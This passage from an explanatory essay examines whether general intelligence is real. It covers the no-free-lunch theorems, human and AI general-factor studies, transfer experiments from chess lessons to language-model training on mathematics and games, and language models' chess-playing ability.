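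Part of the dispute is therefore about words. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun as expecting machines to "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent", and a commenter there suggests that a reasonable position close to his would be to object only to the name AGI and prefer "human-level AI". But whether specialists will outperform generalists and whether people can adapt only to a narrow range of tasks are questions of fact.

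### General or universal

The paper followed a public argument in December 2025. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) reports that LeCun said on a podcast that people are general only "in all of the problems that we can imagine", and that there are many problems they cannot imagine. His view of intelligence is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's. According to The Decoder, he thinks it comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan.

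Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would cover every computable environment. Hassabis agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from, but he argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He said human brains and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He also thought it amazing that people had invented chess, and that Carlsen could play it so well with a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering.

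Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, its memory, time and attention are finite, so it can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They argue that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

They are right that the comparison with Turing machines doesn't show much. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, even without a learning program installed. Being able to run any program is different from being able to discover the right one. And with unlimited time, an exhaustive search would succeed as surely as a quick learner.

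But the "tiny sliver" doesn't establish much either. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible rules for giving a yes or no answer based on them. With a hundred facts, writing down one arbitrary rule could take 2¹⁰⁰ bits, or about 10³⁰, far more than any existing computer can store. A bee, a person and a supercomputer can all handle practically none of the possible rules, so the size of the sliver is no help in judging whether a person is more general than a bee.

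The Carlsen example concerns peak skill. Breadth depends on whether he could learn chess at all, and he could, even though chess is only about 1,500 years old and evolution cannot have prepared anyone for it. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that a domain should count only if people reach a high level in it by machine standards, but human breadth would then shrink every time someone wrote a better program, even though people could still do everything they did before. Fast Company reports that many people in AI and neuroscience respond similarly, saying that humans can be generalists without being the best at every task, especially compared with machines such as calculators.

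### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case for specialists with the no-free-lunch theorems, which they summarise as showing that no single algorithm works best for every problem. Igel and Toussaint state the theorem for search exactly in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

Suppose that a program is looking for a good solution in a finite set. A function *f* assigns each solution one of a finite number of values. The program tests one solution at a time, never repeats a test, and may use the results so far to choose the next one. Let *c*(*f*, *m*, *a*) be any measure of how well program *a* has done after *m* tests, based only on the values it has found. Then for any two programs *a* and *b*, any number of tests *m* and any score *k*,

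number of functions with *c*(*f*, *m*, *a*) = *k* equals number of functions with *c*(*f*, *m*, *b*) = *k*,

where the count includes every possible function. If all functions are equally likely, every program therefore has the same average performance.

If each of four boxes either contains a prize or is empty, there are 16 possible arrangements. Anyone who opens two boxes will find no prize in four of the arrangements, one prize in eight and two prizes in four. This is true whichever two boxes they open, even if they look in the first before choosing the second.

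Similar theorems apply to learning from examples. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), every learning algorithm has each possible level of error in equally many learning situations. Suppose someone has watched the sun rise on a thousand mornings. Of all the imaginable sequences that begin with a thousand sunrises, exactly half have no sunrise the next morning. If every sequence were equally likely, the thousand sunrises would provide no evidence about tomorrow. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) argues that anyone who uses the theorem to deny that a general-purpose algorithm exists is assuming a world in which past examples provide no evidence about new ones.

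In such a world, a specialist, a generalist and a program that guesses at random would all do equally well on average across all possible problems. A specialist does better only if the problems that actually occur belong to its speciality, and the theorem does not determine which problems occur.

A sharper version of the theorem covers the case where only the functions in some set can occur and each is equally likely. All search programs tie on that set if and only if shuffling the values of any function in it among the solutions always produces a function in the set. The table applies this to four boxes, exactly one of which holds a prize, and gives the average number of boxes that each of two searchers opens before finding it.

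| Where the prize may be | Opens from left to right | Opens from right to left |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four boxes, with equal chances | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Any box except the last, with equal chances | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| The first box 70% of the time, each other box 10% | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Only the first row satisfies the condition for a tie. The condition is rare even in this tiny example. The 16 arrangements of prizes can form 65,535 non-empty sets, and only 31 of them meet the condition.

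Rarity alone would not prove much, since real problems might be among the exceptions. Igel and Toussaint therefore point out that in real problems, similar solutions tend to have similar values. For example, a slight change to a bridge's design usually changes its strength only slightly. Shuffling the values would give some similar designs very different strengths. A set of functions that excludes such jumps therefore fails the condition, and some search methods must do better than others on it.

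David Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems, warns against concluding too much from this. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020), he explains that he used the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a mathematical tool and never claimed it was true. An algorithm does well when it matches the problems it will face, and knowing only that some problems are more likely than others is not enough to choose an algorithm. In the example of the boxes, someone who knows only that the chances are unequal still cannot tell which end to start from.

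He illustrates this with cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing whichever method best predicts held-back data. Choosing the method that predicts worst would succeed just as often over all possible problems. No scientist would do this, because everyone already assumes a world where methods that have worked on unseen data tend to keep working.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence that one learner can suit many kinds of problem. The researchers measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the data, as Legg and Hutter did for environments. Almost all randomly chosen datasets are incompressible, but real ones have much shorter descriptions. Neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. When the researchers rearranged tables of data on airline delays and clicks as images, networks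 designed for computer vision learned to predict well from them, although the tables had no spatial structure. GPT-3 gave exponentially higher probability to simpler number sequences, and even untrained language models gave higher probability to simple continuations.

Wolpert would reply that a preference for simplicity is an assumption about the world and does not refute his theorem. That is correct, but specialists depend on an orderly world too. The experiments by Goldblum and colleagues show that quite different domains share enough structure for one kind of learner to work in all of them, but they do not show that a generalist will match a specialist at the specialist's own task.

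### From "not perfectly general" to "not general"

Yudkowsky answered the no-free-lunch objection in 2008, when he proposed his cross-domain definition. He accepted that no mind could optimise in all possible universes, most of which contain only random heat, and that people are better at throwing spears than at writing computer programs. But he described the domain humans operate in as "not too complicated processes in low-entropy lawful universes", rather than the savanna where they evolved. Low-entropy here means orderly enough to contain patterns. This domain is a tiny part of what is mathematically possible, but it includes chess, chemistry and spaceflight.

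He later argued that puzzles such as reversing a cryptographic hash show that no intelligence is perfectly general, but that it is a mistake to infer from this that there is nothing remarkable about people learning a far wider variety of domains than chimpanzees do. *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) makes a similar criticism of LeCun, arguing that he can deny general intelligence only by quietly widening the comparison to all possible problems in all possible universes.

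Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this response. Chollet calls human intelligence general in a limited sense, which they consider a contradiction in terms. But people often use "general" for limited things. A general practitioner treats a wide range of illnesses but sends some patients to a surgeon. Goldfeder and colleagues make a better point when they say that the wording affects research. If developers treat people as the model of generality, they may spend their effort imitating human abilities and neglect useful tasks that no human can do.

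### Whether specialists win

The argument from finite energy does not depend on the no-free-lunch theorems. Its conclusion that each task gets almost no energy holds only if a system prepares separately for infinitely many tasks. But a learner can wait to prepare for a task until it meets it, and can reuse what it learned from earlier tasks.

Suppose ten tasks each take 10 units of training, and 8 of those units go toward knowledge that all the tasks share. Ten separate specialists need 100 units, while one system that learns the shared part once needs 8 + 10 × 2 = 28. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help a system learn others with a common structure. A developer who used all 28 units on one task might still get a specialist that does it better than the general system, as happened when a network trained only on Atari games outplayed the broader Gato.

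Proponents of this objection also point out that some large models send each input to specialised parts of the network, and treat this as an admission that specialisation is necessary. But the definition of intelligence as prediction and steering doesn't depend on how a system works inside, so a model is broad if its specialised parts together cover many domains.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting because nobody needs a system that performs well in every possible environment. It asks instead whether a generalist might be hopelessly worse than a specialist in ordinary environments. The essay's example uses invented ratings from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific ability, which are multiplied to give a system's overall power. A system rated 10 for each ability has a power of 1,000, while one rated 100, 5 and 5 has 2,500. If both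 took the same effort to build, the specialist would be more powerful, even though multiplication penalises weak abilities. A specialist rated 40, 5 and 5 would only tie with the generalist, so the outcome depends on how much peak skill developers gain by giving up breadth.

A commenter replied that people can specialise in thousands of domains, such as chemical engineering and programming, although evolution never produced an animal specialised in either. General learners that later specialised were the first to master those domains. The essay's author answered that human society took a long time to reach its present power and did so by building on earlier work. This is a fair qualification about speed, but people still had to learn the earlier work before they could build on it.

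Google DeepMind's model for forecasting hurricanes provides a current test. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, and the US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared it with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

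Here a specialised system did better than human experts who can do many other things. Goldfeder and colleagues would expect this on a well-defined task where forecasters can score predictions against what each storm does. But Lowry compared the model only with people's forecasts, so we can't tell from his result whether a more general AI system with the same data and computing power would have done worse.

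The result also does not show that generality is the wrong goal. The model predicts where a hurricane will go, but someone still has to decide whether to evacuate a city, which depends on its roads, its hospitals and whether residents will agree to leave. The center's forecasters can combine the model's predictions with their own knowledge. A general AI system could use a specialised forecasting model in the same way, without having to forecast as well itself.

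### Strange intelligence and the missing scale

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, also from February 2026, raises a separate objection. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that some systems are more general than others. In their view, intelligence means using information to reach goals, and it is more general when it covers more kinds of goals and environments. But they argue that goals and environments are too numerous and varied for anyone to rank all systems on a single scale without arbitrary choices.

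Any such scale depends on how its makers choose, weight and combine the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a "Model X" that gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56. They argue that there will always be a "Model Y" that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

Using people as the standard for general intelligence is still arbitrary. Human plans would quickly fail in the deep sea, in interstellar space or inside a star, and people cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Those who raise this objection suggest that calling a self-driving car unintelligent because it cannot enter a chess tournament may be as unfair as a dolphin blaming people for their poor skills in the sea.

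Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". An intelligence is familiar to the extent that it resembles ours in its behaviour or inner workings, but this resemblance does not make it better. One of their examples of strange intelligence is image classifiers, which can recognise objects under a huge range of conditions but can give absurd answers when an image is changed too slightly for people to notice. They cite experiments from 2019 in which classifiers responded consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. They compare the resulting mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

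Some comparisons of breadth hold despite this objection. If one system, such as GPT-5, does everything on a stated list at least as well as another, such as GPT-4, and does some things better, no weighting of the tasks can rank it lower. The same is true of learning if one system can learn everything the other can, at least as quickly, and can also learn things the other can't.

Stockfish and a person do not fit this pattern, because Stockfish is better at chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel still accept that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Suppose a test covers twenty domains. Stockfish scores 100 at chess and 0 at everything else, while a person scores 10 at chess and 50 in each of the others. With equal weights, the person averages 48 and Stockfish averages 5. Stockfish has the higher average only if chess gets more than about 36% of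 the total weight.

An examiner could produce that result by splitting chess into eleven domains, such as openings, endgames and fast games, and weighting all thirty domains equally. The engine would then win by 36.7 to 35.3. The choice of domains can therefore decide a ranking, but few people would choose this list unless they wanted the engine to win.

Two broad systems with different strengths are harder to compare because reasonable lists may rank them differently. If systems that were good at one thing were usually good at the rest, most lists would produce much the same ranking. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect a single scale to lose a great deal of information, partly because different kinds of intellectual skill are only weakly correlated in studies of animals.

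## Whether abilities in different domains rise together

Systems that do well in one domain might usually do well in others because of transfer, where learning one domain makes a system better at another, or because a common cause, such as a bigger budget, raises both abilities. Test scores alone don't distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters when a developer trains a model only on mathematics. With transfer, that training would also bring the model nearer to competence in law or engineering. If only the budget connects those abilities, the model will gain nothing in law until the developer pays for legal training too.

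### Shared subproblems

Yudkowsky argues that domains that look very different often require much of the same mental work. He gives the example of an AI that drives blue cars. To drive any blue car reliably, it has to cope with roads it has never seen, and driving a red car takes the same ability. Its makers would have to add something special to stop it from driving red cars. To show what is in dispute, Yudkowsky invents two people with absurd views, one of whom thinks an AI could easily learn to drive blue cars without being able to drive red ones, because the cars look different.

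A short program that lists every position can play noughts and crosses, which disproves the other person's belief that playing it requires an algorithm general enough to do anything a human can. Yudkowsky points out that even superhuman Go did not need general intelligence, although some people had seriously predicted that it would.

Two domains can share nearly all their training, like driving blue cars and driving red cars, or almost none, like noughts and crosses and driving. Most pairs fall somewhere in between. In the earlier example of ten tasks that shared 8 of their 10 units of training, a system that had learned one task already had 80% of the training it needed for the next. Many disagreements about AI are about how much a particular pair of domains shares. For example, people disagree about whether a system could be a superhuman engineer and still understand human psychology badly.

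Yudkowsky thinks people tend to underestimate how much different domains have in common. An ancient Greek who knew nothing about the brain would have seen little overlap between the work of a ship's captain and that of a smith, but both rely on the cerebellum, which helps correct movements as they happen. He argues that if learning about the brain tends to reveal such overlap, we should already expect more of it than we can see. But AI research has sometimes revealed less overlap than people expected. Those who thought Go would require general intelligence overestimated how much it has in common with other kinds of thinking.

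### Humans, chimpanzees and accumulated knowledge

Yudkowsky's main evidence that abilities in different domains depend on shared cognitive work is the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and human brains are only about three times as large. Yet people are far better at learning a huge range of things, including many that evolution cannot have prepared them for. This gap opened in only a few million years, so a fairly small set of changes must have improved many abilities at once.

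In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how suddenly AI might overtake people. One of Yudkowsky's contributions, *Surprised by Brains*, imagines two observers, neither of whom has seen an intelligence before, arguing about what early humans might achieve. The sceptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of the human genome and so will be 95% as good at trading ideas. The believer expects chimpanzees to fall far behind but can only guess at the reason. Perhaps learning in childhood compounds, or perhaps a mind has to pass some threshold and a single missing part can keep it from doing so. When a reader called this a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed and said that if it proved anything, the debate would be over.

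Hanson thought that ability accumulates from many separate pieces of knowledge and technique, most of which help with only a few tasks. In a comment on the essay, he attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to how innovations spread. Early humans stumbled on some key improvements to the brain but had no way to pass them on to chimpanzees. Humans, however, have copied and taught one another's innovations, so the first group to make a discovery has gained less of a lead over other humans. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can borrow a neighbour's improved cortex the way they could borrow a better tool.

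The comparison with chimpanzees is strong evidence against the idea that every ability needs its own evolved faculty. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from better learning by each individual and how much from language, which lets each person learn what millions of others have found out. Someone who grew up alone would not invent chemistry. On both accounts, a few changes in the brain made a great many domains accessible to humans. But if Hanson is right, a person still has to learn each domain piece by piece, and mastering chemistry will not make them much better at law. To test that, we need to look at whether people who already have a general ability to learn improve at other things when they get better at one.

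### Chess players and chess lessons

Psychologists have studied this question most closely in chess, where ratings measure skill precisely. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reports that chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of mental ability, which is equivalent to 7 or 8 points on an IQ scale.

Among chess players, the better ones tend to have higher mental ability, but the relationship is weak. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill had an average correlation of 0.24 with four broad abilities: solving new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. On average, each ability therefore accounts for about 6% (0.24 squared) of the differences in chess skill.

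The correlation between chess skill and the ability to solve new problems was 0.32 among young people and only 0.11 among adults. This may be because experts come to rely on what they know about chess rather than on general ability. But all the adults in these samples had official ratings and most of the young players did not, so Burgoyne and colleagues could not separate the effect of age from the effect of skill. The rated players also differed less from one another than chess players in general do, which tends to lower any correlation.

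None of this shows that chess makes people more intelligent, since intelligent people may be more likely to take up chess and do well at it. To find out, researchers have to teach chess to some children and compare them with others. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Beyond the 64 Squares*, combined 24 such studies with 5,221 participants. On average, children taught chess scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups on academic and mental tests.

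However, almost none of these studies gave the comparison group a new activity. Children may try harder after any exciting change to the school day, and their teachers may expect more of them. Researchers can allow for this by using an active control group, which does a different new activity, rather than a passive one, which carries on as usual. The table shows the average benefit in standard deviations for chess and for two other kinds of training that Sala and Gobet reviewed.

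| Training | Compared with a passive control group | Compared with an active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 (almost all of the studies) | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Most of the benefit disappears when studies use better comparison groups, so it probably came from novelty and expectation. Working-memory training, in which people practise holding information in mind, did improve performance on other memory tasks, by 0.44 standard deviations even against active controls. Psychologists call this near transfer. Far transfer is an effect on a loosely related domain, as it would be if chess training improved mathematics.

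Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?*, ran two experiments comparing chess lessons with lessons in another board game and with normal schooling. In the first, 233 Italian pupils had 25 hours of chess lessons, 25 hours of draughts lessons or only their normal classes, then took a six-question mathematics test. After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 correct answers, the draughts group 1.75 and the group with only normal classes 1.83, differences that chance could easily produce. In the second experiment, one class had 15 hours of chess and another had 15 hours of Go in place of some mathematics and science lessons, while a third kept its normal timetable. The third class averaged 2.60, the chess class 2.30 and the Go class 1.63. With only 52 pupils and such a short test, the second experiment could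 easily have missed a modest benefit.

Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2018) report that a much larger trial in England also found no effect on mathematics, reading or science test results a year after the chess lessons ended. The trial involved 4,009 pupils at 100 schools, and the chess groups had 30 hours of lessons, which were meant to replace subjects such as music or physical education (Education Endowment Foundation, *Chess in Primary Schools*). There was no active control group, but novelty would have raised the chess pupils' scores, so its absence can't explain why they did no better. Testing a year later could have missed a benefit that faded quickly.

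Sala and Gobet explain these results with a theory by the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, who held that transfer depends on how much two domains have in common. A strong chess player recognises tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, but this knowledge doesn't help with algebra. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches a similar conclusion about general mental training and performance in sport.

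The theory is close to Yudkowsky's hypothesis of shared subproblems, and the results don't refute it. People can use one general ability to learn both chess and algebra without improving that ability by practising either. But the results are evidence against the expectation that skill in one demanding domain will improve performance in the others. How far this applies to AI is uncertain, since 30 hours of lessons add very little to a child's experience, while training can change much of what a model does.

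### The general factor in test scores

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman found that pupils' marks in French correlated 0.67 with their marks in English and 0.88 with a score based on all their tests together. He inferred that a common factor, now called *g*, contributes to performance on all the tests.

Researchers have looked for a similar factor in language models by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. They first work out how strongly every pair of benchmarks correlates. They then look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models, followed by a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains. If *k* benchmarks all correlate with one another at *r*, the first sum captures a share of

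(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

The first factor explains 20% of the variance even when five benchmarks are unrelated, and 90% when each pair correlates at 0.875. Its share therefore means little without the number of benchmarks. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers usually run the same calculation on random numbers and discard any factor that is no larger than chance would produce.

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while David Ilić found a single general factor. In 2024, Ilić and Gilles Gignac again found a general factor among 591 models, and larger models tended to score higher on it.

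Newer analyses mostly find one dominant factor, though they differ on what else there is:

- *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It finds one factor, which accounts for 75% of the variation.
- *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) covers 19 models and five benchmarks. The first component accounts for 90%, compared with the 40–60% typical of *g* in people. The second accounts for 7% and separates school-level word problems and short programming tasks from harder mathematics and science.
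- *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) attributes almost 70% to the first factor, but finds that as many as three are larger than chance would produce.
- *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds a first factor more than five times the size that chance would produce, and a second that is smaller than chance would produce.
- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) keeps five factors. Its preferred model also treats the size of a language model as a separate influence on its scores, so that size is not mistaken for an ability.

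Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the first component accounted for about half of the variation in its collection of scores. The second component, described in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at operating computers and doing office tasks, but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. This component seems to reflect what Anthropic chose to work on.

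### Why a common factor is not evidence of transfer

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why the first component dominates. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Both worlds would produce much the same benchmark scores.

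A small calculation shows how strong a correlation separate work can produce. Suppose that developers train two unrelated skills separately and raise each by one point a year. Individual models vary around the average for their year with a standard deviation of one point, independently for each skill. If *V* is the variance of the release years in the sample, the two skills have a correlation of *V* / (*V* + 1). With equal numbers of models from each year, this gives:

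| Release years in the sample | Correlation between the two skills |
|---|---|
| One | 0 |
| Two | 0.20 |
| Six | 0.74 |

In this example, improving one skill does not improve the other. A sample of models from a six-year period still shows a strong common factor, because newer models are better at both.

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. (Its description of the method gives the last two figures the other way round.) Epoch AI warns that models released years apart rank in a similar order on almost any test, and real samples do cover long periods. One of its benchmarks includes models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Model size has a similar effect, because training a larger model on more data of every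 kind usually raises all its scores.

Someone who knows a model's results on several benchmarks can predict its results on another fairly well. But those results do not show what would happen if the next round of training covered only one subject. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. It thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is stronger evidence, though that data might also produce gains in other domains.

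Human *g* cannot settle the matter either, because it describes differences among people, who all have broadly the same kind of brain. Yudkowsky compares this to an engineer who wants to build the first flying machine, and who needs to know how birds stay in the air at all. A factor that explains why some pigeons fly slightly faster than others would be of little help. In the same way, *g* might explain why one pupil learns both French and mathematics faster than another, but both pupils may have equal amounts of whatever separates them from a chimpanzee. Human *g* also does not imply that practising French improves mathematics, and the chess trials show that two abilities can be correlated without much transfer between them.

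### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

Developers can test transfer in a language model directly by training it in one domain and measuring its ability in others before and after. They mainly use two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked answers, often from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and gets a reward for the correct ones.

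In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by training copies of a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 14 billion weights, on the same mathematics problems. They tested each copy on three groups of four benchmarks. The figures are average percentages.

| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | Other tasks (conversation, instructions, factual accuracy) |
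|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation of a stronger model's reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(Huan and colleagues print 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores they list average 51.0.)

Both methods made the model much better at mathematics, but imitation more than halved its average score on the tasks that need little reasoning, while reinforcement learning raised that average by 7.5 points. The model's coding score fell from 29.7% to 21.9% with imitation and rose to 40.6% with reinforcement learning. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason, and improvements again transferred better to other tasks in the models trained with reinforcement learning.

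Much of the gain in other reasoning comes from one planning benchmark, on which the untrained model scored only 10.7% and every trained version scored above 65%. Such a large jump from training on mathematics alone suggests that the untrained model may have had trouble answering in the required format. Without that benchmark, reinforcement learning still raises the average from 36.6% to 46.2%, but imitation raises it only to 37.5%.

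Huan and colleagues think that imitation does more damage because it changes the model's internal representations more. Their evidence is mixed. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the imitation training in the table shifted the representations by 38.2 units and halved the score, while reinforcement learning shifted them almost as much, by 36.9 units, but raised the score. The probabilities the models gave to possible next words are better evidence. Reinforcement learning changed those probabilities much less than imitation did, and on mathematics problems it mainly affected logical words such as "but" and "so".

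Other experiments with reinforcement learning on mathematics found less transfer. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports gains on mathematics tests outside the training set but limited gains in science, code and logic. The largest models, also with 14 billion weights, got worse at logic puzzles as training went on. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that general reasoning and coding scores stayed level or rose slightly in two smaller models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore usually seems to do little harm in other domains, but the large gains that Huan and colleagues found are not typical.

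### Training on games

Games are a harder test of far transfer, because a model can practise them without seeing any mathematics or science. AlphaZero's shogi network used nothing that its chess network had learned, so it is not a precedent for such transfer. But a language model already has a lot of general knowledge when it starts to play.

In *GlyphBench* (2026), Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 100 simple video games, drawn as grids of text symbols. They trained another copy of the model the same way on 100 mathematics problems, and a third on 100 coding problems. They then gave the untrained model and the three trained copies the same 3,100 puzzles from Reasoning Gym, which includes algebra, geometry and graph problems. The untrained model solved 56.0%, the coding version 59.0%, the mathematics version 62.3%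 and the games version 63.5%.

Some Reasoning Gym tasks are games, but the model also improved on the 23 that are not. With a shorter limit on answer length, its score on those tasks rose from 48.5% to 58.1% after it trained on games. The advantage of games over mathematics is less certain. It was only 1.2 percentage points, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained each version once, so a second run might have reversed it. The mathematics training also used only 100 problems, so the result may understate how much training on mathematics can help.

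Learning to play games helped the model with short puzzles, but these tests showed no clear gain in competition mathematics or software engineering. On problems from mathematics competitions, the model scored 78.6% before it trained on games and 78.4% after. Its score fell from 9.6% to 7.2% on one set of real software repairs and rose from 8.0% to 8.9% on another, but chance could explain both changes.

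In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a much larger improvement. They used a language model to write 26 new two-player games, added three existing ones, and produced hundreds of variants. A larger Qwen model played the games against itself, and a smaller one learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model's average score on 13 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning rose from 45.5% to 62.5%.

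Most of that improvement did not depend on games. When the smaller model imitated the same teacher on the same amount of non-game reasoning material, its average rose to 60.8%, so games added only 1.7 of the 17 points. A further stage of reinforcement learning, in which the smaller model played against itself, raised the average to 64.9%. Imitation damaged other abilities in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, but the gains from imitation here show that it doesn't always do so, although the two teams used different models and tests.

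Li and colleagues' control matters for earlier work too. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models on the same three existing games and tested whether self-play carries over to mathematics and general reasoning. But a comparison with an untrained model can't separate the effect of a game from the effect that almost any practice in reasoning would have.

*Play to Generalize* (2025) used two simple games to train models that can process images, and found that each game helped with different parts of mathematics. A game about rotating three-dimensional objects, for example, improved reasoning about angles and lengths. Training on both games improved results in every category. Reinforcement learning also transferred to mathematics better than imitation on the same game data. In *Stratagem* (2026), models trained on several games outscored models trained on any one of them on six of nine benchmarks.

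Training on a game helps most with problems that use the same skills, as Thorndike and Woodworth's theory predicts. *REASONING GYM* (2025) similarly found that training a small model on some tasks in a category consistently improved its performance on another task from that category.

If each domain shares only some of its subproblems with any other, a developer who wants broad ability should train on many domains instead of training much more on one. Li and colleagues found that transfer increased modestly with the number of game families. With the same amount of training text, training on all 29 families gave an average of 62.5%, compared with 60.6% for the original three.

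## How broad current AI systems are

Developers train today's leading language models on many domains at once. A single model can translate a letter, debug a program and explain a blood test. This makes it almost the opposite of Stockfish, which only plays chess.

### Language models at the chessboard

In August 2025, eight language models played a knockout chess tournament on Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for testing AI systems. OpenAI's o3 won every round 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reports that Grok had looked strongest until the last day, when it began to blunder. Before the final, Elon Musk of xAI called Grok's good results a "side effect" and said the company had "spent almost no effort on chess".

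A few knockout games are weak evidence of playing strength, so the organisers also ran more than 40 matches between each pair of models. The models received the game as text, without tools and without any check that their moves were legal. Chessdom reports that the organisers used these matches to estimate a human rating of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok.

That makes o3 slightly stronger than the 1604-rated amateur in the earlier example. Stockfish's rating has passed 3700, so by the Elo formula o3 would score about one point in 100,000 games against it. The formula is unreliable over such a wide gap, and engines and people are rated against different opponents. Stockfish would still beat every leading language model, as Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* acknowledges.

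*LLM CHESS* (2025) rates models by having them play an engine at several levels of strength. It treats the engine's rating at each level as fixed, then finds the rating at which the model's expected total score under the Elo formula equals its actual total. For example, a model that scored 3 points in 10 games against an engine rated 1000 would be rated about 853. A model can also lose by failing to follow the instructions for submitting a move, so the rating doesn't measure only chess skill.

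Such failures can be very common. *ChessArena* (2025) counted replies that its software could not read, as well as illegal moves. It tested some models both with and without a list of the legal moves in each position.

| Model and mode of play | List of legal moves | Unreadable replies | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, standard | No | 51.1% | 1.6% |
| o3, blindfold | No | 7.4% | 2.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | No | 16.9% | 8.7% |
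| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, standard | Yes | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | No | 0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, blitz | Yes | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In standard mode, the software could not read half of o3's replies, yet o3 chose top moves about as often as in blindfold mode (78.6% and 77.2%). Most of its failures in standard mode were formatting errors. The smaller Qwen model's replies were always readable, but nearly a third of its moves were illegal. All seven of its wins without the list came from opponents forfeiting, whereas all seven with the list were checkmates.

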